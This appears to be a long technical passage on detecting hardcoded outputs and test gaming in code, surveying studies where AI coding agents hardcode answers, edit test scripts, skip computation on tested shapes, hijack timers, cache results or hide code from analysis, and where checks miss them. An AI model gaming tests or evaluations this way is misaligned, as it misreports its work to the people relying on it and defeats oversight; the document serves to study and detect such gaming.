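| Reduction responds to thickness | 0 | 0 | 174 | 0 |
| Wait responds to temperature or grain size | 0 | 0 | 174 | 26 |
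| Speed responds to force or temperature | 0 | 0 | 174 | 92 |

The last row shows that 53% of the controllers never changed the rolling speed with force or temperature on the test inputs. Some of them may respond only in conditions that the tests did not include, and the failure counts also include controllers that crashed. A fixed setting is not necessarily a mistake either, since the handwritten controller always waits 10 seconds between passes.

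The audit took a median of 0.05 seconds per controller and at most 0.24 seconds, so it could run on every candidate during the search. It found nothing that the researchers classed as an error. The most common warnings were that interval analysis could not confirm the limits on height reduction (55% of controllers) and that the code might divide by zero (45%).

Three of the requirements concern monotonicity, meaning that one quantity must never move the wrong way as another increases. Z3 could prove or refute these only where the tool could translate the code. The tool uses self-composition with an inequality. For example, to check that higher force never leads to a higher speed, it makes two symbolic copies of the controller, gives them the same inputs except for force, and looks for a case where the copy with more force rolls faster.

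The translator could not handle array operations or calls to helper functions. All 174 controllers chose their height reduction from an array of permitted values, so the tool checked that monotonicity requirement only through tests. It also checked responsiveness only by running the controllers. For the 47 controllers whose speed calculation could be translated for Z3, comparing two copies of the calculation in the solver could have settled whether the speed ever responds to force.

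Proofs of monotonicity also do not rule out hardcoded outputs, because a constant never moves in the wrong direction. A bug in the audit tool made its translator keep a variable's old value when it could not handle an assignment. The tool therefore analysed the best controller as if its height reduction were always 0, and "proved" that thicker slabs get larger reductions. With a target of 5 mm, the controller actually requests a reduction of 2.0 mm at a thickness of 7.00 mm but only 0.7 mm at 7.05 mm. The 207 test inputs did not reveal this violation either.

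Siboni and colleagues found that the bug had produced proofs for 63 controllers and refutations for 45. After they fixed it, the tool produced neither, so all 174 controllers were left for the tests to check. Another check compared a fixed formula with itself instead of examining the controller, so it reported a proof for all 174. The corrected check, which concerns waiting times and grain size, proved the requirement for 98.

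The audit did not reveal that the best controller could stall. In one simulation, it had to roll a 100 mm slab down to 2 mm. At 5.400015 mm, it had 3.400015 mm left to remove, but its finishing step runs only if the amount left is within the largest permitted reduction, which was 3.4 mm. The controller therefore skipped that step, and another branch requested a 0.5 mm reduction. The simulator ignores reductions below 1 mm, so the slab stayed the same and the controller repeated the request until the simulation ended.

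The controller failed to finish in 5 of 42 scenarios outside the conditions used in the search. It had passed the 11 safety and responsiveness requirements, but none of them required it to make progress. The 2 mm target was also outside the audit's assumed range of 5 to 15 mm, though the 0.7 mm request at 7.05 mm shows the same fault inside that range. Siboni and colleagues propose an additional rule that would catch this fault: if at least 1 mm remains and a 1 mm reduction is permitted, the controller must request at least 1 mm.

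## What does running the function on changed inputs add?

The steel-rolling audit fell back on tests wherever its translator could not turn a controller into a formula. Tests need no translation, because Python itself handles the arrays, helpers and library calls. The simplest check for an ignored parameter keeps all the others fixed, changes that one and compares the two results:

```python
import random

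def find_weight_effect(quote, pairs=100):
    for _ in range(pairs):
        distance = random.randint(1, 1000)
        w1, w2 = random.sample(range(1, 51), 2)  # two different weights
        if quote(w1, distance) != quote(w2, distance):
            return w1, w2, distance   # the quote depends on the weight
    return None                       # no dependence found
```

For the correct function, the first pair proves that the weight matters. A result of `None` is only evidence of independence, and that evidence is stronger if the parcels vary, so the code picks a new distance for each pair. If weight affected the charge only beyond 500 km, a check that always used 300 km would never detect the effect.

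### How many draws are enough?

Let $p$ be the probability that a random pair gives two different quotes. The probability that $n$ independent pairs all miss the dependence is

$$(1 - p)^n.$$

For $p = 0.01$ and $n = 100$, this is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. To bring the risk below 5%, a tester needs roughly $3/p$ pairs. The first two rows below are for a flat-rate carrier that charges extra only for certain weights between 1 and 50 kg.

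| Dependence | $p$ | Missed by 100 pairs | Pairs for a risk below 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| surcharge above 30 kg | 49% | almost never | 5 |
| surcharge at exactly 50 kg | 4% | 1.7% | 74 |
| rarer condition | 1% | 37% | 299 |
| very rare condition | 0.1% | 90% | 2,995 |

The lookup table in variant 7 is an extreme case of a rare dependence. It stores two of the 50,000 possible parcels (50 weights times 1,000 distances) and quotes 10.00 for the rest. The probability that 100 random parcels include a stored one is

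$$1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{2}{50{,}000}\right)^{100} \approx 0.4\%.$$

The function therefore almost always looks constant. (The code above draws two parcels per pair, so 100 pairs raise the figure to 0.8%.) A reviewer who runs the check thus finds a fake that the backward slice, constant propagation and the solver's two-copy query all fail to flag.

This only works if the parcels don't come from the tests. A check that starts at (5, 300) finds that the quote changes and passes the fake. Testing libraries can cause the same problem. Hypothesis, a Python library that generates test inputs, tries 100 random inputs by default. Since April 2025, it has also searched the program's source code for constants and sometimes used them as inputs. This makes it better at finding a rare branch such as `if weight_kg == 37`, but also more likely to try a stored parcel.

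Counting the different results gives a rough estimate of the solver's count. On 100 random parcels, the correct function returns about 97 different quotes, and variant 8, whose distance charge is frozen, returns about 43. The lookup table nearly always returns a single quote for all 100.

Randomness can make a function's output seem to depend on its input when it doesn't. A fake that returns `12.50 + random.uniform(-1, 1)` gives different quotes for almost every pair of parcels, even though it ignores the weight. A tester can detect this by calling the function twice with the same parcel and checking whether the quotes differ. For variant 9, a tester can replace the pricing service with a stand-in that always raises an error, and the quote then never changes.

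Zhang and colleagues used a check of this kind to find the three KernelBench tasks whose correct output is always zero. They ran each task's reference program with three random seeds on the standard inputs and on the same inputs multiplied by 3, by 0.01 and by −1. On the standard inputs alone, other tasks also appeared constant, mostly deep neural networks whose outputs were too small to distinguish from rounding error. Only the three zero-output tasks stayed constant under all four sets of inputs.

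### Relations between outputs

A shipping quote that changes with the input may still be wrong. Property-based testing runs the function on many random inputs and checks a condition that every correct implementation must meet. If the condition compares the outputs for related inputs, testers call it a metamorphic relation. For example, a heavier parcel must not cost less to ship over the same distance. The tester can check this without knowing the right price for either parcel.

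F# for Fun and Profit's *The Enterprise Developer from Hell* (2014) shows how such conditions can fail. In it, a malicious programmer has to write an addition function and does only what the tests require. When the tests check a few known sums, the programmer writes a lookup table with one entry per test. Comparing the function's output with `x + y` for 100 random pairs of inputs would defeat the table, but the test would then contain a second implementation of the function.

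The tester checks that an addition function gives the same result when its inputs are swapped, and that adding 1 twice equals adding 2 once. The programmer passes both tests with a function that always returns 0. That function fails a third test, that adding 0 to a number returns that number, because this test requires the output to depend on the input.

The programmer then writes a function that adds if either number is below 10 and multiplies otherwise. It passes all three conditions because those conditions only add 0, 1 or 2, or swap the numbers. A more general condition, that $(x + y) + z$ must equal $x + (y + z)$, exposes the error after 38 random tests, with the numbers 8, 2 and 10.

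The relation between weight and price has the same weakness as the monotonicity requirements in the steel-rolling audit: all six constant variants satisfy "a heavier parcel must not cost less". Requiring the price to rise removes this loophole:

```python
from hypothesis import given, strategies as st

@given(st.integers(1, 49), st.integers(1, 1000))
def test_heavier_costs_more(weight, distance):
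    assert shipping_quote(weight + 1, distance) > shipping_quote(weight, distance)
```

The table compares the check for any change with these two relations, each applied to both weight and distance.

| Variant | No change found for | "More must not cost less" | "More must cost more" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6, constants | either parameter | passes | fails |
| 7, table of tested inputs | either parameter, almost always | almost always passes | fails |
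| 8, frozen distance | distance | passes | fails for distance |
| 9, service up | neither parameter | passes | passes |
| 9, service down | either parameter | passes | fails |

The weaker relation can catch variant 7 if testing starts from a stored parcel, because the quote falls from 12.50 to 10.00 when the weight rises from 5 to 6 kg. The visible test inputs are therefore good starting points for this relation, although they are bad ones for a check that looks for any change.

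The stronger relation rejects a legitimate price list that charges the same for everything up to 2 kg. It also accepts a made-up formula with the wrong rates, as long as the price goes up. For the shipping task, the tariff allows exact relations: one more kilogram adds 0.50 and one more kilometre adds 0.02. Together with one known price, these determine every quote for whole kilograms and kilometres:

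$$f(w, d) = 12.50 + 0.50\,(w - 5) + 0.02\,(d - 300) = 4.00 + 0.50\,w + 0.02\,d.$$

Few real functions have such a simple specification, and a tester who has one could compare the quotes with it directly.

### Tracking marks during a run

Dynamic taint tracking attaches marks to values while the program runs. The value 5 enters with the mark "weight", and each operation passes its operands' marks on to the result. Both marks reach the quote in the correct function, but neither does in variants 1 to 5 if the tracker follows only explicit flows.

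Because the marks travel with the values, the tracker can follow a fee stored under two names, or a callback that a static tool cannot identify. But in variant 6 the subtraction still passes on the weight's mark, even though the result is 0. The tracker also misses dependences through code that didn't run. If a function sets `heavy = False` and changes it to True only above 20 kg, the second assignment doesn't run for a 5 kg parcel, so `heavy` gets no mark from the weight.

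Deleting code and rerunning the tests avoids the problem of marks that remain after a cancellation. *Where Tests Fall Short* (Maton, Kapfhammer and McMinn, 2026) illustrates the difference with a Java method that builds an XML element from a name and some content. Its only test checks that the result contains the closing tag, so the test still passes when the line that adds the content is deleted. A dynamic slice, which traces the dependences in one run, includes that line because it helped to build the string.

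On 30 classes from six Java projects, deleting statements one at a time took a median of 19.9 seconds per class, compared with 273.2 seconds for dynamic slicing. Deletion was also better at finding code that the tests barely check. When the researchers planted artificial faults in the statements each method had flagged, the tests caught a median of 32% of the faults in statements flagged by deletion and 76% in those flagged by slicing.

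### Would the tests fail if the function were constant?

Extreme mutation testing applies the same idea to whole functions. A tool replaces a method's body with a constant return and runs the tests. If the tests still pass, they execute the method but don't check what it does, and researchers call the method pseudo-tested.

*Will My Tests Tell Me If I Break This Code?* (Niedermayr, Juergens and Wagner, 2016) introduced the approach with a small class that stores a number. Its test starts from 0, adds 6 and checks that the total is even. The test executes every line and branch, but it would still pass if the `add` method did nothing, because 0 is also even.

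The tool tried up to two replacement bodies for each method. For example, it made a method that returns a whole number return 0 in one version and 1 in the other. It counted the method as pseudo-tested only if the tests passed with both versions. If a method returned nothing, the tool emptied its body.

In *A Comprehensive Study of Pseudo-tested Methods* (2018), Vera-Pérez, Danglot and colleagues repeated the experiment on more code with a new tool, Descartes. They found pseudo-tested methods in every project, including those whose tests executed most of the code.

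| Study | Projects | Pseudo-tested share of the methods examined |
|---|---|---|
| Niedermayr and colleagues, unit tests | 6 | mean 11.4% (range 2–19%) |
| Niedermayr and colleagues, system tests | 8 | mean 35.5% (range 6–71%) |
| Vera-Pérez and colleagues | 21 | 2,540 of 28,808, or 9% (range 1–46%) |

Unit tests check a small piece of code, while system tests run a whole program and check its final output. The higher rate for system tests suggests that a constant deep inside a program is more likely to go undetected when tests check only the final output.

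Two of the faults that Vera-Pérez and colleagues reported to developers show how a method can pass its tests even when its body is replaced by a constant or by nothing. In the Commons Codec library, a test called a method on pairs of names that should match but never checked the results, so a method that always returned false would have passed. When the researchers added the missing check, the first pair of names turned out to be wrong. In Commons IO, a test for a class that writes the same data to two outputs only compared the outputs with each other. A method that wrote nothing also passed, because two empty outputs are equal. The developers of both libraries accepted the fixes.

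These rates probably understate how easily someone could hide a constant. A method counts as pseudo-tested only if the tests pass with both replacements, but a fake needs only one constant that passes. *Extreme mutation testing in practice* (2021) calls a method "partially tested" when just one replacement passes. The tools also choose their constants without using the expected answers. If the shipping quote had only the test on (5, 300), Descartes would try 0.0 and 0.1, both would fail, and it would class the function as "required" by the tests, although the constant 12.50 passes.

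A better check for this purpose would record what the function returns during the tests. If the function always returns the same value, a constant can replace it without failing any test, unless the tests also check its side effects. In the two shipping tests, the function returns 12.50 and 11.00, so no single constant can pass both.

In other ways, the rates overstate the problem. They include methods that return nothing, which can't have a hardcoded result. Some pseudo-tested methods also matter little. Vera-Pérez and colleagues reviewed 101 of them with developers, who thought only 30 deserved more testing.

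Extreme mutation also can't identify a function that is already fake. Descartes skips methods that return a literal constant, so it would not examine variant 1. In the other constant variants, replacing 12.50 with 0.0 makes the tests fail, just as it would in the correct function. Extreme mutation is therefore most useful before an agent starts work, to find functions whose tests would accept a constant. *Descartes* (2018) describes a prototype that looks for pseudo-tested methods in commits and pull requests, which could also help a reviewer.

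Replacing the whole body is too coarse for partly hardcoded functions, and *Mind the Gap* (2023) finds that it helps little once the obvious gaps are closed. In *Exploring Pseudo-Testedness*, Maton, Kapfhammer and McMinn (2024) therefore removed single statements in 27 Java projects. They found 722 statements whose removal no test detected, 48% of them outside pseudo-tested methods. If the distance charge in the shipping function had its own line, `fee += 0.02 * distance_km`, removing that line would show whether any test depends on the charge.

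### GPU kernels on hidden inputs

Changed inputs can reveal shortcuts in AI-written code, as an example from KernelBench shows. GPT-5.5's ReLU kernel returns its input unchanged, but it passed because the standard tests contain no negative numbers. Its 374-fold speedup was the largest in the benchmark. The kernel skips the computation only when the input has 4,096 rows and 393,216 columns, as in the tests, and runs a correct ReLU for any other size.

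Because of the size check, the test result depends on which property of the inputs is changed. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* criticises KernelBench for varying only the values of its inputs and not their shapes or memory layouts, and estimates that this overstated the share of correct kernels by 31 percentage points. But changing the shape would make GPT-5.5's kernel switch to its correct code and pass.

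Zhang and colleagues kept the input shapes fixed and changed the values. They think a kernel may be optimised for one shape, since a loop of known length can run much faster, but should not rely on every number being positive. Their hidden tests used the same four sets of inputs as their search for constant tasks, and a kernel had to be correct on all four. Negating the inputs caught the most failures, including the ReLU kernel.

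Seven models each made five attempts at every task, and the fastest correct kernel counted. The researchers also made the comparison harder by switching on TF32, a GPU mode that speeds up matrix multiplication at slightly lower precision. Under the original rules, GPT-5.5's kernels were on average 1.43 times as fast as the reference. With both changes, the average fell to 0.88, slower than the reference, and no other model did better.

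Most of that drop came from the faster reference, not the hidden inputs. The table counts a task under "hidden inputs" if at least one model's kernel passed the standard tests but failed a hidden one, and under "faster reference" if at least one model's speedup fell by half or more.

| Tasks affected by | Single operations | Chains of operations | Whole networks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hidden inputs only | 26 | 2 | 1 | 29 |
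| faster reference only | 16 | 32 | 5 | 53 |
| both | 0 | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| neither | 58 | 61 | 43 | 162 |

Hidden inputs mattered most for single operations such as ReLU, where a shortcut can replace the entire calculation. They cut GPT-5.5's average speedup on these operations from 1.37 to 1.17. For chains of operations, the faster reference had already cut the average from 1.67 to 0.88, and hidden inputs lowered it only slightly further, to 0.85.

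Not all of the 35 tasks affected by hidden inputs involved deliberate shortcuts. In one, GPT-5.5 calculated a variance as the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean. This formula is algebraically correct, but subtracting two nearly equal numbers magnifies rounding errors. The kernel was accurate on the standard inputs but wrong by up to 0.236 when they were three times as large.

The hidden tests also let some shortcuts through. Two language models reviewed the code of 453 kernels that had passed all four sets of inputs and still beat the faster reference. Both models flagged the same six. Zhang and colleagues judged two of these legitimate and four to be real hacks:

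- **A wrong index.** One task averages a loss over about a billion numbers. Kimi K2.6's kernel paired each row, instead of each column, with a target value. With random inputs the two averages are almost equal, and scaling or negating the numbers doesn't change that. A test in which one row was far larger than the rest could have exposed the mistake.
- **A frozen factor.** Gemini 3 Flash's kernel had to divide a list by its overall length. The list consists of 32 parts that normally have length 1 each, so the overall length is $\sqrt{32}$, and the kernel uses that number without measuring anything. Like the distance charge in variant 8, this is a hardcoded intermediate value. It is wrong only when one of the parts is empty or nearly so, which never happened with random inputs.
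- **An early stop.** GPT-5.5's kernel multiplies a row of numbers step by step and stops once the running product reaches zero, leaving the remaining results at zero. Calling this a hack seems harsh, because zero times any finite number is still zero. The result can differ from the reference only if an infinity or "not a number" comes later in the row.
- **A missing random start.** Claude Sonnet 4.6 replaced random starting values in a neural network with zeros. After 512 steps the effect on the output was too small for the tests to detect.

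After the researchers removed the test inputs and sizes from the prompts for these four tasks, the models' new kernels did not use the shortcuts.

If the transformations are fixed, someone can also write a fake that passes the tests. In each of the four ReLU tests, the numbers are all positive or all negative, apart from an occasional zero. A kernel could check one nonzero number, then return the whole input if that number is positive and zeros if it is negative. It would pass all four tests without applying ReLU to each number. One test with both positive and negative numbers would catch it.

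## What has been found when AI-written code was screened for hardcoded outputs?

Coding agents often hardcode answers when the tests for a task are unfair, but rarely when the tests are fair. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) gave the same 154 difficult contest problems to three commercial agents, all running models from 2025. These were OpenAI's Codex (GPT-5), Anthropic's Claude Code (Claude Sonnet 4) and Google's Gemini CLI (Gemini 2.5 Pro). Each agent had ten minutes per problem in a folder that held the problem, a solution file, a test script and a file of test inputs with their expected answers. The agent could copy the answers into its solution or edit the tests.

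Nine of the problems have unfair tests, which either accept only one of several valid answers or contradict the problem statement.

| Solutions that | Codex | Claude Code | Gemini CLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| hardcode answers, 145 fair problems | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| hardcode answers, 9 unfair problems | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| use a heuristic, 145 fair problems | 1 | 30 | 0 |

The agents hardcoded answers in 4 of 435 solutions to fair problems (0.9%) and in 9 of 27 solutions to unfair ones (33%). When a problem has several valid answers but the tests accept only an arbitrary one, copying that answer is almost the only way to pass.

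The 0.9% figure for fair problems excludes heuristics, which Gabor and colleagues count separately. Some heuristics solve small inputs properly but return a fixed value, such as 0, for large ones, so their output is hardcoded for part of the input range. Others only restrict the search for an answer. Including every heuristic would raise the rate to 8%, so the share with some hardcoded output lies between 0.9% and 8%.

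Programs passed tests by returning constant outputs before language models wrote code. Gabor and colleagues cite GenProg, an evolutionary programming system that had to produce a list-sorting program. The test checked only that the output was in order, so GenProg's program passed by always returning an empty list.

### One in three passing submissions broke a requirement

*TestJack* audited 4,487 submissions that had passed the tests of five coding benchmarks, all by recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Of these, 1,545 (34.4%) violated a requirement of their task. The audit counted any violation, including a forgotten feature, so this figure is not a hardcoding rate.

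An AI agent running GPT-5.5 carries out each audit. It builds three copies of the project: one with the submission, one with the benchmark's reference solution and one with neither. It splits the task description into separate requirements and finds the new branches that the official tests never run. It also looks for shortcuts in several ways, three of which bear on hardcoding:

- **Expected values in the code.** The agent runs the literal comparison described earlier and judges each match. Its instructions describe matches on common constants, such as 0 or an empty string, as usually harmless.
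- **Special-cased inputs.** The agent looks for conditions that recognise the tested inputs, then changes an input slightly and runs the code again. This would expose the lookup table in variant 7.
- **Stubs behind a working surface.** The agent lists every function, option and behaviour that the task names, and checks that each exists and works.

For every suspected fault, the agent must then write a test that fails on the submission and passes on the reference solution. If it can't, the finding is recorded only as a note. A second agent checks the tests against the task description alone and rejects any that require more than the description does. One valid failing test is enough to refute a submission.

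The results break the refutations down by benchmark, not by cause. DeepSWE accounted for 1,240 of the 1,545 refutations, or 80%. The audit refuted only 61 of 805 submissions on the older SWE-bench Verified.

Most of the faults that *TestJack* describes in detail are ordinary omissions. In one task, 42 submissions passed the official tests for a new store of web cookies, and a cheaper version of the audit refuted 24 of them, none for returning a stored answer. Nine crashed when a caller supplied the store for a single request, and two ignored one of the input types listed in the task. The other 13 failed tests on domain names that end in a dot or on cookies reserved for secure connections. In another task, a submission collected the names of album images but never created the database column for storing them. It passed because the only graded test checked the collecting step. These examples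 were chosen, so the missing percentage can't be calculated from them either.

One case does involve a constant. The task, from the Open Library project, was to move readers' notes from one book record to another and report how many moves failed because of a conflict. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a branch that reports 1 failure whenever there is a conflict, however many notes are affected. The official test has exactly one conflict, so the code passes.

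Most static methods would struggle with this constant. A rule against constant returns would not match, because the 1 is only part of the result. Comparing literals with the tests would find the 1, but so many programs contain a 1 that a reviewer would probably dismiss it. A backward slice would make the count appear to depend on the data, because a conflict decides whether the branch runs. An analysis of explicit flows alone could show that nothing calculates the count from the notes. The audit used a test with two conflicts, which immediately reveals the fixed count. *TestJack* does not claim that the model meant to cheat, because the task description gives an example with "one failure".

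Another submission cheated without hardcoding a constant. The official test required some compressed data to be shorter than a baseline, so the submission truncated the data to one byte less than the baseline. The output passes the length test but is no longer a valid compressed file. A dependence analysis would not detect this, because the output still depends on the input.

### Kernels that run but do nothing

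The company Makora met a different kind of fake when it trained GPT-5 to write GPU kernels by reinforcement learning. Tehrani, Emara and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation*, describe a reward of zero for a wrong kernel. A correct kernel that runs $s$ times as fast as the output of PyTorch's own compiler earns

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(1 + s - 1.8)}}.$$

At equal speed, $s = 1$ and the reward is 0.55 out of a possible 1. A submission can therefore earn about half the maximum by handing the work back to PyTorch, if it loses little speed. The output is correct and depends on every input, unlike that of variant 1, but the custom kernel is fake because it contributes nothing to the output.

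To catch this, Tehrani and colleagues check whether the program can reach a custom kernel:

1. Parse the code into a syntax tree and list the functions marked as GPU kernels.
2. Start from the main class and collect every name it mentions. Look up the functions and classes with those names, collect the names they mention, and continue until nothing new appears.
3. If no kernel is among the collected names, set the reward to zero.

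This check resembles a backward slice but is coarser. It follows names forward from the start of the program, whereas a slice follows values back from the result. The table applies the check's three steps to the six hacks that Tehrani and colleagues observed. For each hack the check would accept, the table also lists a method described earlier that could expose it.

| Hack | Reachability check | What could expose it |
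|---|---|---|
| calls PyTorch's own operator, with no custom kernel | rejects | – |
| defines a kernel but never uses it | rejects, unless another kernel is reachable | – |
| puts the kernel in a branch that never runs | accepts | constant propagation, if it can track the condition |
| runs the kernel and ignores its result | accepts | a backward slice from the `return` |
| lets PyTorch do the work, then copies the result with a kernel | accepts | removing the copy and rerunning the tests |
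| adds zeros or multiplies by ones | accepts | algebraic simplification |

The last hack looks like this:

```python
y = pytorch_result
y = triton_add(y, torch.zeros_like(y))
return y
```

The name `triton_add` is reachable and the kernel runs, so it passes the check. A backward slice would also correctly include the call, because the returned value passes through it. To detect that the kernel is pointless, a tool must model `zeros_like` as producing only zeros and `triton_add` as adding its arguments, then apply the identity $y + 0 = y$. Variant 6 needs the same kind of algebra to remove a false dependence, whereas here the dependence is real but the call doesn't change the value.

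Code that passes the reachability check goes to a second instance of GPT-5, which judges it using a prompt that lists the known hacks and includes a label for unknown ones. Running the static check first saves money because it costs almost nothing and removes the crudest fakes before the model processes them.

### What 589 rejected kernels contained

In *SOL-ExecBench*, Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026) at the chip maker NVIDIA ran AI agents on 235 tasks that involved writing fast GPU kernels. They rejected 589 submissions (14.5%) for gaming the evaluation.

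| Shortcut | Submissions | Share of all | Main defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| calculating at lower precision | 259 | 6.4% | tighter limits on numerical error |
| replacing the functions that measure time | 134 | 3.3% | checking that the functions are still the originals |
| hiding work where the timer doesn't look | 100 | 2.5% | a ban on parallel GPU streams |
| reusing a cached output | 67 | 1.6% | new copies of the inputs, and a model judge |
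| other types | 29 | 0.7% | thread counts, random inputs and a model judge |

None of the types is a constant written into the code. Cached output comes closest. A kernel of this type calculates the result properly during the correctness check, stores it under the input's memory address, and returns the stored copy during the timed runs. The stored results form a lookup table like variant 7, except that the key is an address and the program fills in the answers as it runs. A backward slice would not flag this kernel, because the first call does calculate the result from the input. Lin and colleagues prevent the reuse by moving the inputs to a new address before every run, so that the key never matches.

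The absence of constant kernels from the list is weak evidence of how often agents tried them. The evaluator compares each kernel with the reference on several random inputs and rejects outputs that are all zero when the reference's are not, so a constant kernel would normally fail as incorrect and not be counted as a shortcut.

The static part of this screening is a language model that reads each submission before it runs. Lin and colleagues pool its rejections with those of the runtime checks, so we can't tell from the 589 how many either would have caught alone. In some submissions, agents also hid code from source analysis by disguising compiled machine code as a long text string, which the program loaded when it ran. Slicing, taint tracking or a model judge would have only the string to analyze.

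A speed limit provides another warning. For each task, Lin and colleagues estimate the shortest time that the hardware allows:

$$T_{\min} = \max\left(\frac{\text{arithmetic operations}}{\text{operations per second}},\ \frac{\text{bytes moved}}{\text{bytes per second}}\right).$$

One task has an estimated minimum runtime of 0.06 milliseconds. If a kernel finished in 0.01 milliseconds, either it would have skipped work or the estimate would be wrong. Lin and colleagues treat any result below the minimum as a reason to inspect the kernel. A kernel that returned a constant without reading its input would often be this fast. But the estimate uses only input sizes and ignores algebraic shortcuts, so the check would also flag a kernel that correctly reduced `mean(softmax(x))` to a constant.

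### Graders that always report success

AI models also write the programs that score other AI models, and these programs can return hardcoded scores too. In *CUA-GYM*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) built 32,112 training tasks for agents that operate desktop and web applications. Each task has a Python function, written by a language model, that inspects the computer's final state and returns a score from 0 to 1.

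Every grader must return 0 for the starting state and 1 for a correctly finished one. This pair of runs proves that the grader isn't constant, but a partly hardcoded grader can still pass. Suppose the task is to create a spreadsheet with a chart:

```python
def reward(folder):
    score = 0.0
    if os.path.exists(folder + "/report.xlsx"):
        chart_verified = True
        if chart_verified:
            score = 1.0
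    return score
```

The file is missing at the start and present at the end, so the scores are 0 and 1 as required. But an agent that saved an empty file under the right name would also score 1.

Wang and colleagues scan each grader's text and syntax tree for six forbidden patterns. One is a success flag set directly to true, as in `chart_verified = True`. The others are a placeholder value that the code never replaces with a real check, a fixed score of 0.5 or 1.0 given without inspecting the computer, points given just because a file exists, calls to outside programs, and a comment describing a check that the code doesn't perform. A match ends the round, and the model that wrote the grader gets the matched pattern as feedback. After five failed rounds, the pipeline drops the task.

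Like lint rules, the scan can miss a hardcoded output rewritten in an equivalent form. For example, `chart_verified = os.path.getsize(path) >= 0` contains a calculation, but it is true for every file that exists. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that loose checks and checks of something that only tends to accompany success can remain.

Two later filters also look for such problems. In the first, several language models vote on each task, which removed about 3,100 tasks. In the second, a strong agent attempts the remaining tasks, and a separate model judges the final screenshot. If that model's verdicts and the grader's scores disagree too much, the grader goes back for revision. This filter removed another 1,278 tasks. Neither number measures what the scan missed, because the filters also remove tasks that are unclear, impossible or too easy.

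### Held-out tests against model judges

Gabor and colleagues applied two kinds of detector to the same contest solutions, so the detectors can be roughly compared. Before each run, they hid 30% of the problem's tests, up to ten. They treated a solution as suspicious if it passed all the visible tests but failed at least one hidden test.

This rule picked out 14 solutions by the three agents. Seven were hacks, three were heuristics, and four were honest attempts, of which three were too slow and one missed an edge case. Human reviewers confirmed 14 hacks, so the rule identified half of them. Of the other seven, four passed both the visible and hidden tests, including a correct solution by Gemini that counts as a hack because the agent had altered the test script. The remaining three failed the visible tests. In the fair problems, for example, Claude sometimes hardcoded a few answers and still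 didn't pass.

Language models that read the finished code did better. The table covers the 308 solutions by Codex and Claude, except for the last row, which gives the hidden tests' results for all three agents.

| Detector | Hacks missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2 of 12 | 3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2 of 12 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 3 of 12 | 1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 6 of 12 | 2 |
| Hidden tests | 7 of 14 | 4 |

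The published total is 12, but the detailed tables add up to 11. Both of GPT-5's misses were on a problem with an incorrect test. The human reviewers mostly read solutions that at least one detector had flagged. A hack that every detector missed would count as honest, so the true miss rates may be higher.

Two of GPT-5's false alarms show how hard it can be to distinguish hardcoded outputs from legitimate code. In one problem, the tests require a number of decimal places that varies from answer to answer. Claude calculated the correct value, compared it with a list of known answers, and printed the matching one in the expected format. A comparison of literals would also flag this code, because the answers are written in it. Gabor and colleagues count it as legitimate because it calculates the value and hardcodes only the formatting.

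The measured rate of hacks depends as much on the definition as on the detector. GPT-5 marked 4.5% of Claude Sonnet 4's solutions as hacks under a strict definition and 25.3% when heuristics also counted.

Short contest programs are also easy to judge. On its own longer tasks, METR found that GPT-5 missed the same share of hacks as here, 16.7%, but wrongly flagged 4.6% of honest runs, compared with 1% here.

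Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026) set a harder test in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote realistic transcripts of coding sessions based on a list of 54 kinds of hack, along with similar-looking harmless sessions. Three software engineers checked the transcripts and kept 517, of which 249 are harmless. The sessions average 26 turns, and Claude's instructions asked for hacks that emerge gradually.

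The best judge, GPT-5.2, scored 45% on single transcripts and 63% when it saw several together. These scores are not the share of hacks found. They are macro F1 scores, which average

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

over the two classes, "hack" and "harmless". Precision is the share of a judge's labels that are right, and recall is the share of real cases that it finds. With this mix of transcripts, a coin toss would score about 50%, and a judge that called everything harmless would score 33%. So 45% is very poor.

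A judge can score low because it is cautious. Claude Opus 4.5 raised no false alarms on single transcripts but missed most of the hacks, and its score rose by 34 points when it was given ten transcripts at once. All the judges did better when they could compare transcripts, and they named the type of hack more accurately when more of the other transcripts were harmless. A reviewer with several submissions for the same task could probably get better results by giving them to the judge together.

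These judges handle some kinds of hardcoding better than others. They were fairly good at recognising code written for particular test cases. But the list of hacks puts hardcoded values under degenerate implementations, and the judges tended to describe such code as poor engineering. They also accepted some hacks because the user in the transcript had accepted them. A reviewer looking for constants might therefore get better results by asking a judge which lines calculate the quote from the weight than by asking whether the code is a hack.

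### Confirming a static finding by running the code

Static findings and failed tests produce different false alarms, so requiring both removes many of them. A strict rule confirms a hack only if three conditions hold:

$$\text{static finding} \;\wedge\; \text{passes the weak evaluator} \;\wedge\; \text{fails the strict evaluator}.$$

The weak evaluator is the set of tests that the agent could see or was trying to pass. The strict evaluator adds hidden tests or a comparison with a trusted solution. If suspicious code passes the weak evaluator but fails the strict one, it gives wrong answers and the weak tests would have accepted it.

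Suppose the shipping company requires a surcharge of 11.00 for parcels above 30 kg. The weak evaluator runs only the two visible tests, the strict one also tests random parcels, and the static check compares literals in the code with the expected prices.

| Function | Static finding | Weak | Strict | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variant 7, table of tested inputs | 12.50 and 11.00 | passes | fails | confirmed |
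| Correct function with surcharge | 11.00 | passes | passes | cleared |
| Honest function that forgets the surcharge | none | passes | fails | ordinary bug |
| Variant 1, bare constant | 12.50 | fails | fails | wrong, but not a successful hack |
| Variant 9, service up | 12.50 | passes | passes | wrongly cleared |

The rule correctly does not flag the surcharge that happens to equal an expected price. It also does not flag the made-up fallback in variant 9, because no test runs the function during an outage.

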